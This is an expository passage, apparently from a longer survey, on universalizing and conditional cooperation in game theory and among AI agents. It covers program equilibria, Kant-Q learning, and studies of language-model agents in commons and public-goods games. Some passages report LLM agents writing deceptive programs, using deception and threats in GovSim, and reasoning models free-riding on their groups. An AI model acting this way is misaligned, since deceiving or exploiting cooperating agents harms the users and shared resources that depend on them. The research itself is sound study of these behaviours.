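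Pessimism does the most lasting damage when either cooperation or defection could sustain itself. Suppose each of ten agents contributes only if it expects at least three others to. If each expects only two, none of them contributes, and seeing this confirms their pessimism in the next round. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre point out that an equilibrium of conditional Kantians requires correct beliefs about how many others cooperate. These agents' beliefs soon become correct because their pessimism has led everyone to stop cooperating.

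Elster thinks cooperation can grow or unravel, depending on people's initial beliefs and thresholds. A core of 10 per cent who cooperate unconditionally might bring in another 5 per cent who need to see that many cooperate, then people who need 15 per cent, and so on. He cites the crowds that grew from week to week in Leipzig before the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, by contrast, people saw their group's average behavior after each round, and cooperation fell to a low level, though not to zero.

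### If everyone cooperated conditionally

A universalizer could also ask whether it would want everyone to follow the conditional rule itself. Suppose all ten players in the fund follow the rule "contribute if at least half of the others do". Two outcomes are consistent with this: either everyone contributes and each player gains 2, or nobody contributes and each player gains nothing.

Even if the players all know that they all follow this rule, they may all defect, because each still has to guess whether the others expect cooperation. This can't happen if everyone cooperates unconditionally, so the conditional rule looks as good only to someone who assumes that the others expect cooperation.

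One remedy is to specify how to begin: "contribute in the first round, and after that contribute if at least half of the others did in the round before". If everyone follows this rule, everyone contributes in every round. A lone follower among free-riders loses 0.7 in the first round and then stops contributing. But the remedy works only if the game is repeated and agents can see what others did. In a game played once, the agent still has to rely on its beliefs.

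Many other rules would do equally well if everyone followed them, as in Parfit's ideal-world objection. Natalie Gold makes a related objection in her review of Roemer's *How We Cooperate*. She argues that when a game repeats, players could universalize any of infinitely many rules, so a theorist can explain almost any behavior afterward by choosing a rule that fits.

In the fund, for example, the rule could require all of the others to have contributed, or half of them, or just one. If everyone follows the same version, the results are the same whichever version it is. With one free-rider in the group, followers who need all of the others stop contributing after the first round, while those who need half keep gaining 1.7 each. With seven free-riders, the three followers who need only one other keep contributing and lose 0.1 each in every round. A threshold of three others is the lowest that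 prevents such lasting losses. Sugden's question picks out this number because it concerns what one would want from the people who are actually contributing, rather than from all ten players.

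## Recognizing who else universalizes

A conditional Kantian may know how many others cooperate and still meet a free-rider. An agent that can also tell who the free-riders are can universalize with other universalizers and play a best response to everyone else. Curry and Roemer's universalizers do this when types are visible, and they drive out the Nash optimizers. But Nash optimizers gain by hiding their type, so universalizers need to recognize one another by something Nash optimizers can't easily fake.

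### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson proposed a simple method in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). Suppose everyone in a population defects, and a few mutants appear who make a costless signal, a "secret handshake". They cooperate with anyone who makes the same signal and defect against everyone else. In the original prisoner's dilemma, handshakers earn 3 with one another and 1 with the other defectors, who always earn 1, so the handshakers spread.

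A mimic can then learn the handshake and defect anyway. If h is the share of handshakers and m the share of mimics, a handshaker earns 1 + 2h − m on average and a mimic earns 1 + 4h. Mimics always earn more, so they replace the handshakers, and everyone defects again. Once mimics outnumber handshakers by more than two to one, the handshakers earn less than 1, which means the mimics exploit them. Robson concludes that the better outcome can arise in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but can't last.

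The handshake works better in the stag hunt, where a few universalizers normally can't spread among hare hunters. With Laslier's payoffs, handshakers who hunt stags only with one another earn 1 when they meet and 0 otherwise, while hare hunters always earn 0. A mimic gains nothing by faking the signal and then hunting hares, because that earns 0.5 against a handshaker and hunting the stag would earn 1.

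Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999) studies what happens after the mimics win. The old handshake no longer identifies cooperators, but mutants with a new one can invade, until mimics learn that one too. As mutations become very rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. The published article of the same title claims only that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation sometimes lasts for long periods. It generally does better when mutual cooperation has a much higher payoff than mutual defection and a lone defector gains little.

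Curry and Roemer suggest that signals would also help people punish one another fairly. A universalizer that defects against a Nash optimizer looks like a Nash optimizer to an onlooker who sees only the defection. If both players had signaled that they universalize, neither could excuse defecting by claiming to have mistaken the other for a Nash optimizer. Somebody would still have to do the punishing, and Roemer's theory was meant to avoid that need.

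### Dispositions that others can partly see

The philosopher David Gauthier relies on character instead of a signal. In *Morals by Agreement* he describes a "constrained maximizer", who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people of the same disposition even when breaking them would bring greater gains. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarizes his argument that acquiring this disposition is rational because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealings with similar people. Constrained maximizers start from self-interest, as Roemer's universalizers do, but from the outset they cooperate only with each other.

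Gauthier's argument depends on how well people can see one another's dispositions. If dispositions were perfectly visible, nobody would make agreements with a person who intended to break them. If they were invisible, that person would get the same agreements as everyone else and could profit by breaking them. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly well but not with certainty.

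Critics can object that a disposition may be rational to acquire but not to act on, since defecting yields a higher payoff once the partner has cooperated. Gauthier holds that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational, but a Nash optimizer would prefer to look constrained and then defect. His argument therefore works only if the disposition is hard to fake. Constrained maximizers sometimes get to cooperate when others never do, but they also sometimes trust the wrong person. Whether they do better overall depends on how often each happens.

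### How accurate recognition must be

Suppose universalizers make up a share k of the population. Each one tests its partner before playing the original prisoner's dilemma, then cooperates if the partner passes and defects otherwise. Another universalizer passes with probability 0.9, and a Nash optimizer passes with probability f. Each universalizer makes its own judgment.

When two universalizers meet, both cooperate 81 per cent of the time, and each is the only one to cooperate 9 per cent of the time. Both defect in the remaining 1 per cent. Each therefore earns

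0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89.

A universalizer that meets a Nash optimizer earns 0 if it accepts its partner and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 1 − f. The Nash optimizer earns 5 or 1, for an average of 1 + 4f. Two Nash optimizers earn 1 each. Over the whole population, a universalizer earns 2.89k + (1 − f)(1 − k) and a Nash optimizer earns (1 + 4f)k + (1 − k). Universalizers do better if

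k(1.89 − 4f) > (1 − k)f,

which is the same as f < 1.89k/(1 + 3k). In the contribution game, where a universalizer gives 2 to partners it accepts and 1 to the rest, the same reasoning gives f < 0.9k/(1 + k).

| Share of universalizers | Prisoner's dilemma: f must be below | Contribution game: f must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.145 | 0.082 |
| 1% | 0.018 | 0.009 |

When universalizers are rare, they need an almost perfect test because nearly everyone they meet is a Nash optimizer. In the prisoner's dilemma with k at 1 per cent and f at 0.018, about two thirds of the partners a universalizer accepts are Nash optimizers. The contribution game requires a more accurate test because two universalizers gain only 0.5 each by recognizing each other, and a universalizer loses 0.5 by trusting a Nash optimizer, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the gain is 2 and the loss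 is 1.

Universalizers lose less by failing to recognize one another than by accepting Nash optimizers. If they accepted each other only half the time instead of 90 per cent of the time, the limit on f at k = 1 per cent would fall from 0.018 to 0.012. A strict test that rejects many universalizers can therefore be better than a lenient one that accepts a few more Nash optimizers.

With an imperfect test, the outcome can depend on the population's starting mix. If f is 0.05, universalizers spread once they make up about 2.9 per cent of the population and decline below that share. A perfect mimic passes as often as a universalizer, so f is 0.9, and universalizers lose ground whatever their share. They can also lose ground without being exploited. If k is 10 per cent and f is 0.18, universalizers earn 1.03 and Nash optimizers earn 1.07, and both do better than under general defection.

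### Programs that read each other

The most direct evidence of how an agent will decide is its decision procedure. In a program game, each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing an action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz developed it in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium", meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

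The earliest cooperative solution is a program now known as CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and the switcher gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Nobody can exploit CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates back.

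The players who submit these programs can be ordinary Nash optimizers, each picking the best program given what the other has submitted. Elster's charge of magical thinking doesn't apply to them, since a player's choice of program affects what the other program does. Istrate uses program equilibrium to extend Kantian equilibrium to more games, but warns that the extension inherits the problems of program equilibrium. One is that bad equilibria remain. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching.

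CliqueBot needs to see the other program's entire text, and it fails if that text differs at all from its own. If two programmers wrote the same rule in slightly different words, their programs would defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". In the accuracy test's terms, f is zero, but universalizers who write their own code almost never accept one another.

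### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues describe a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. FairBot still needs to read the other program's code, but its choice depends on how that program behaves rather than how it is written.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. The argument that they cooperate goes like this:

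1. Suppose there were a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. So one can prove, just from FairBot's code, that *if* its cooperation is provable, then it cooperates.
2. A result in logic called Löb's theorem covers statements of this kind. If the standard axioms of arithmetic prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", they also prove the statement itself.
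3. The axioms therefore prove that FairBot cooperates with its copy.
4. Both copies find this proof, and both cooperate.

The argument also works for two FairBots written differently. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. A proof that both cooperate would therefore make both cooperate, and Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. The two programs can even use different axiom systems, as long as the systems share a suitable core.

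A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a version of FairBot checking only proofs up to a fixed length still cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its axioms prove only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate.

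A small change to the rule removes this protection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem now implies that such a proof exists.

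FairBot also exploits this more trusting program. Duclaux and colleagues settled this open question with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces the other program, and the same swap turns any proof about them into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

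Another variant is closer to universalizing. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that if it cooperates, the other program will too. A universalizer's argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma lacked the premise that the other player will do as it does. This program checks the part of that premise that protects it from a defector.

### When sound programs disagree

Programs that use different methods often cooperate. Oesterheld proves that four of them can all cooperate with one another: FairBot, PrudentBot, grounded FairBot, and the variant that checks what its own cooperation implies. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

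Grounded FairBot uses simulation instead of proof. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. Without that small probability, two copies would simulate each other forever, but it also means that Grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with a program that always defects.

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against unconditional defectors. Suppose grounded FairBot cooperates 5 per cent of the time regardless of its opponent. If PrudentBot requires the other program to defect against unconditional defectors at least 95 per cent of the time, the two cooperate. Raising the requirement to 99 per cent makes PrudentBot defect against grounded FairBot, even though each program cooperates with its own copies. PrudentBot then earns 1.2 on average, and grounded FairBot earns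 0.95.

Barasz and colleagues show that any program of FairBot's general kind that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to cooperate with some slower-moving variant of FairBot. They also describe a program that bases its choice on whether its opponent cooperates with FairBot. Someone could exploit it by writing a program that cooperates with that particular FairBot and no other program.

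PrudentBot exploits unconditional universalizers. They always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so FairBot cooperates with them, while PrudentBot defects and gets the 5 points. Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with the example of a cold virus. The virus could count as "cooperating" with its host by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would feel bound to reciprocate by infecting their friends. That is a good reason not to cooperate with everything that happens to benefit us, but it doesn't show that one may take advantage of a person who cooperates on principle. That person's losses might matter morally even if they aren't included in the payoffs.

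Unconditional cooperators can survive if programs like FairBot keep defectors out. Duclaux and colleagues used the replicator equation to simulate populations of eight types of program that could read one another's code. Every population ended in full cooperation, and in most, FairBot survived alongside unconditional cooperators and a third cooperative program. The eight types did not include PrudentBot, which would have exploited the unconditional cooperators.

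### Judging by similarity

Agents that can't read each other's code may still know roughly how alike they are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. Two agents each see a single number that measures, with some random error, how differently they make the decision at hand. Each agent cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold its designer chose.

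In their example, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are ½ and ¾, the gap is ¼, so the first agent cooperates with probability ¼ and the second with probability ½. The first gets 2.25 on average and the second gets 1.25.

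If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one designer lowers its agent's threshold to 0.9. That agent now defects 20 per cent of the time, which raises its payoff by 0.2. But the two agents have also become less alike, so the other defects 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the first agent's payoff by 0.3. Lowering the threshold therefore leaves the first agent worse off, so full cooperation is an equilibrium.

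This result depends on the payoffs. In the original prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 5, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.9 raises the agent's payoff from 3 to 3.08, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium under this measure. The agents can still settle on a shared threshold of ⅔, at which each cooperates two thirds of the time and earns about 2.56.

Random errors sometimes lead an agent to cooperate with a partner that defects. Two cooperative agents can also fail to cooperate fully because their designers chose different thresholds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in their example, any equilibrium with cooperation requires equal thresholds, so designers who can't communicate must independently choose the same one.

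The choice of similarity measure matters as much as the threshold. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable measure can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Some of these outcomes are lopsided, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates two thirds of the time. If the measure treats the players alike and rates copies as the most similar, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff under some further conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that simple learning methods can reach partial cooperation, though usually only after training that prepares agents to cooperate with copies.

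### Defectors that look the same

A measure of similarity fails if a defector can score well on it. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result that covers this problem and the secret handshake. Suppose each player can always make its program take a different action without changing anything the other program sees. Then every equilibrium in which players don't randomize over programs has the same outcome as an equilibrium of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection, however much else the programs reveal about the agents.

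Code can mislead even when it is fully visible. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that language models wrote programs with both cooperative and deceptive strategies for these games. A program that only judges whether another's code looks cooperative may be misled, while one that proves what the other will do avoids this risk.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated partial visibility, in which a program knows only how likely it is to be facing each of the eight types. They measured visibility as the share of uncertainty about the other program that a signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A program cooperated if it was confident enough that it was facing a type it would cooperate with.

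Cooperation appeared suddenly as visibility rose. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signals were about behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a visibility of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 per cent confidence, a visibility of 0.14 was enough, and when they required certainty, cooperation required full visibility. These thresholds depend on the eight programs in the simulation and on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an open question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high visibility still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

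These simulations also began with random mixtures of the eight types, so they seldom covered the hardest case, in which cooperative programs are rare.

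## Universalizing AI agents among other AI agents

Copies of one AI agent have little need to test one another. They run the same code, so they reason alike when they face the same situation. Each can therefore sensibly consider which action it would prefer all of them to take.

Agents from different developers can't rely on this. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant works for a different user and can't communicate with the others, so one that holds back may only leave more for the rest. Something similar has already happened to small code-hosting websites. Programs collecting training data for language models competed to download from them, and the traffic knocked some offline.

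### How Kant-Q learns

In November 2026 Bharadwaj and colleagues published Kant-Q, a learning algorithm for universalizers that don't know the payoffs of their game. It is a version of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the total reward it expects, now and later, from each action in each situation. In Kant-Q, each entry is the reward the agent expects if *all* agents take that action. A round goes as follows:

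1. The agent takes the action with the highest value in its table, or sometimes a random action, so that it keeps exploring.
2. It receives its reward and a signal that shows whether all the agents took the same action.
3. If they did, the agent moves the value of that action toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation.
4. If they didn't, it leaves its table unchanged.

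In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent therefore ignores every round in which one player cooperates and the other defects. It never records the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, so it compares 3 points for joint cooperation with 1 for joint defection. An ordinary Q-learner records the 5 points and learns to defect.

The other agents affect how often a Kant-Q agent learns, but not what it learns. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all the agents' tables converge to the same values, as long as the agents keep trying every common action in every situation. If a single common action is best in each situation, all the agents end up choosing it. In repeated play of the original prisoner's dilemma, two Kant-Q agents learned to always cooperate and earned 3 points a round, while two ordinary Q-learners learned to always defect and earned 1.

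### A fishery with up to 200 agents

The second test uses a fishery from GovSim, a set of simulated commons that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If less than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and the lake is full again the next month, so each agent can catch 120 tons in a year.

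In the Kant-Q version, an agent can ask for 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tons. If the requests exceed the stock, the simulation hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, until none are left. The lake grows in proportion to the size of the group.

| Learning method | 5 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 120 tons each, 12 months | 120 tons each, 12 months |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 50 tons each, 5.4 months | 20 tons each, 1 month |
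| Ordinary Q-learning | 20 tons each, 1 month | 20 tons each, 1 month |

Independent exploration failed because the agents almost never took the same action. Each agent explored half the time and had eight catches to choose from, so all five would try a particular catch that none of them currently favored at the same time only about once in a million visits to a given stock level. Training lasted a million months in total. Under shared exploration, the agents start their random number generators from the same seed, so they all try the same random catch every month during training without having to communicate.

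This makes the fishery a weaker test of Kant-Q than it seems. The agents' actions always match under shared exploration, so the rule about ignoring mismatches never applies. Ordinary Q-learners with the same seed would make the same updates. The success in the fishery is therefore explained by the seed rather than the Kantian rule. A developer can give a common seed to its own agents but not to everyone else's. The prisoner's dilemma is better evidence for the rule, because the agents there explored independently.

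### One free-rider on the lake

Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that Kant-Q neither detects nor punishes a defector. Suppose an agent has learned the repeated prisoner's dilemma by playing with its copy, and each round counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. The agent values cooperation at 30 points in total, and one round of joint defection followed by cooperation at 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. If it then meets an agent that always defects, the two never cooperate in the same round, so the value of cooperation stays at 30 no matter how often the agent scores 0. Apart from occasional random moves, it keeps cooperating forever.

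Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't put a defector in the fishery, but its rules let us work out what one could do. Suppose four trained Kant-Q agents share a full lake of 100 tons with a free-rider that always asks for 50 tons. In the first month the four take 10 tons each and the free-rider takes 50, leaving 10 tons, which double to 20. The Kant-Q agents would want everyone to leave such a small stock alone until it recovered, so they take nothing. The free-rider takes all 20 tons, and the fish die out.

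A more patient free-rider would do far better. If it asks for 30 tons in the first month, the remaining 30 double to 60. The Kant-Q agents again take nothing, since the lake would refill if everyone did the same. The free-rider takes another 30 tons, the lake refills to 60, and this repeats every month.

| Agents on the lake | Each of the first four catches | The fifth catches |
|---|---|---|
| Five Kant-Q agents | 120 tons | 120 tons |
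| Four Kant-Q agents, one that asks for 50 | 10 tons | 70 tons |
| Four Kant-Q agents, one that asks for 30 | 10 tons | 360 tons |
| Five agents that ask for 50 | 20 tons | 20 tons |

Both free-riders exploit the Kant-Q agents, which would have caught twice as much if everyone had caught as much as they could. The patient free-rider also catches three times what it would have caught by cooperating. A universalizer on the two-player lake kept its catch of 3 whoever it met, but a Kant-Q agent adjusts its catch to the stock, so a free-rider that keeps the stock low can stop it from fishing at all.

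### Prompts and a greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues originally built GovSim for language models. In their 2024 tests, five agents running the same model managed the fishery, a pasture or a river that their factories polluted. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, but its agents preserved the resource for all 12 months in only 53 per cent of runs. Most of the other models usually exhausted it within a month or two.

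Piatti and colleagues then added a statement to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent gained 29 more units, out of a possible 120. This is a large improvement, but the statement also gave the agents a limit that was already calculated, so the test doesn't show whether they had lacked the idea of universalizing or only the right number. It also doesn't show how universalizers fare among free-riders, because every agent received the statement.

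In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm before a free-rider joined them with instructions to maximize its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average gain fell from 66 units to 35. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. Kant-Q agents can't respond to a free-rider by talking to it. But the four GPT-4o agents weren't given the universalization statement, which might have helped them resist the newcomer or made them easier to exploit.

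*The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) used GovSim to test a wider range of uncooperative strategies, including deception and threats. Cooperative agents kept the resource stable for all 12 rounds, while the uncooperative strategies made it collapse within one to seven rounds.

### Learners with different morals

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained agents with different moral rewards in the same population. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5. Selfish agents learned from their own points. Eight other types learned from rewards for other things, such as raising the joint payoff, being kind, or making payoffs unequal. Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' latest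 moves, picked a partner and played one round. Tennant and colleagues ran each population 20 times.

One type of agent, called "Deontological", follows a norm of conditional cooperation. It receives a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, and no reward or penalty otherwise. When these agents were the majority, they almost always cooperated, but the population as a whole cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent in populations made up mostly of utilitarian or kind agents.

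The Deontological agents also earned the fewest points of any type, partly because they sought out aggressive partners. Their norm allows defection against a defector, so they ran little risk of breaking it with such partners. These partners exploited them and had no incentive to stop.

Kantian agents of Roemer's kind might avoid this problem. The Deontological agent's reward leaves out the points from the game, so it doesn't fall when the agent is exploited or rise when the agent defects as its norm permits. The points do count for Roemer's universalizer, so it has a reason to prefer cooperative partners if it can choose. The experiment is better evidence about the risk of rewarding an agent only for obeying a norm than about universalizing.

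### Reasoning models as free-riders

Identical code doesn't guarantee cooperation, since copies can all follow a selfish rule. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents, all running the same model, play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round an agent could contribute up to 20 tokens and join an institution whose members rewarded and punished one another. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often free-rode. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, and o1-preview did so in 51 per cent. Four models not trained to reason this way never contributed so little.

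The pattern was uneven, though, as the reasoning model o3-mini never free-rode at its medium setting but did so 30 per cent of the time at its high setting. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run. All these models are old, and the experiment shows that copies can fail to cooperate, not what a reasoning model would do to a group of cooperators. The agents saw each other only as anonymous participants, and o1-mini explained that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff given what the others had been contributing, which is how a Nash optimizer reasons even when all the others are copies of itself.

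### Mixing current models

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) puts different models in the same group. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds, paying 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool each round. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p. Each player keeps 20 units if everyone pays an equal share, and expects 40(1 − p) if nobody pays. A universalizer maximizing its expected payoff would therefore pay 20 units in total if p is above ½ and nothing if it is below.

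Most of the models didn't behave this way. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk, although at 10 per cent risk they would have kept 36 on average by paying nothing. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid about 20 when there was no risk, which caution can't explain. They seem to have habitually paid equal shares, which looks like universalizing only when equal shares are best. When told that only its own payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna came closer to the universalizer's choice, paying about 8 units at 10 per cent risk and 20 at 90 per cent.

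The habit is also fragile. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game by paying a total of almost exactly 120 units. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in every round except the last, when it paid nothing. When one Qwen agent replaced one of the six Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. A group that pays more than necessary can still reach the target when one member underpays, but it also encourages free-riding. Grok 4.20 typically paid about 35 units, and GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 when it played with five Grok agents.

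Huynh and colleagues then simulated agents that copy others with higher payoffs. In a population of six, all playing in one group, Qwen3-235B did best because the agent that contributes least to a group always keeps the most. At 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at risks of 50 and 90 per cent. In this larger population, an agent that causes its group to miss the target still earns more than its groupmates, but it also competes with agents from groups that reached the target.

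### Larger groups

Willis and colleagues studied larger groups by having Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in advance. They asked each model for some strategies that served the group and others that served the agent itself, and the model turned them into code. Each of 512 simulated users then chose a model and one of the two kinds of instruction, and users tended to copy those whose agents earned more. The table shows where the populations ended up, with total payoffs scaled from 0 (the lowest possible) to 100 (the highest).

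| Game | Cooperative instructions, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Cooperative instructions, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperators did better in small groups because some of those groups happened to contain only cooperators. In the public goods game, the temptation to defect also grew with group size. The game doubles each contribution and divides it among everyone, so a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of 4, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64.

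This doesn't contradict Huynh and colleagues' finding that a larger population favored the cooperative model. They kept the groups at six players and enlarged the population, while Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups. For assistants that share an online service, group size may matter more than population size, since hundreds of them could be using the service at once.

### Which repairs have had a test

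Conditional cooperation has had the most direct test in mixed groups. In the public goods game, the cooperative strategies from Claude and GPT were, on average, closest to a rule that cooperates if at least one of the three other players cooperated in the previous round. Gemini's were closest to a rule that requires all three to have cooperated. In groups that mixed a model's cooperative and selfish strategies, payoffs for Claude and GPT collapsed when the cooperative share fell to about 40 per cent. Payoffs for Gemini held up better, but mainly because even its selfish strategies often cooperated. Nobody told the models to universalize, so these tests concern threshold rules in general.

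Researchers have also tested recognition, using programs that read one another's code and simple learners that can see how similar they are. The universalization prompt has been tested only in groups where every agent received it.

Partial weights, universalizing only over fellow universalizers, and new reference points still seem to be only theoretical proposals for AI agents. None of these experiments used them. Mane and Ratnaparkhi (2023), in *Peer-to-Peer Network*, propose Kantian agents as a remedy for free-riding in file-sharing networks, and cite an estimate that nearly 85 per cent of users of one such network, Gnutella, shared no files. But they compare a pair of Kantians with a pair of Nash optimizers and leave out the pairing of a Kantian with a Nash optimizer, where the free-riding would occur.

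Bharadwaj and colleagues propose that a Kant-Q agent should check whether the others are Kantian and play a best response if they aren't. They haven't tested this either, and on the lake the check would have to work before the first catch. Suppose the four Kant-Q agents identified the free-rider as soon as it took 50 tons. With 20 tons left and the free-rider about to ask for 50 more, their best response would be to grab what they could, about 4 tons each. They would end up with 14 tons each, less than the 20 they would have caught if everyone had grabbed from the start.
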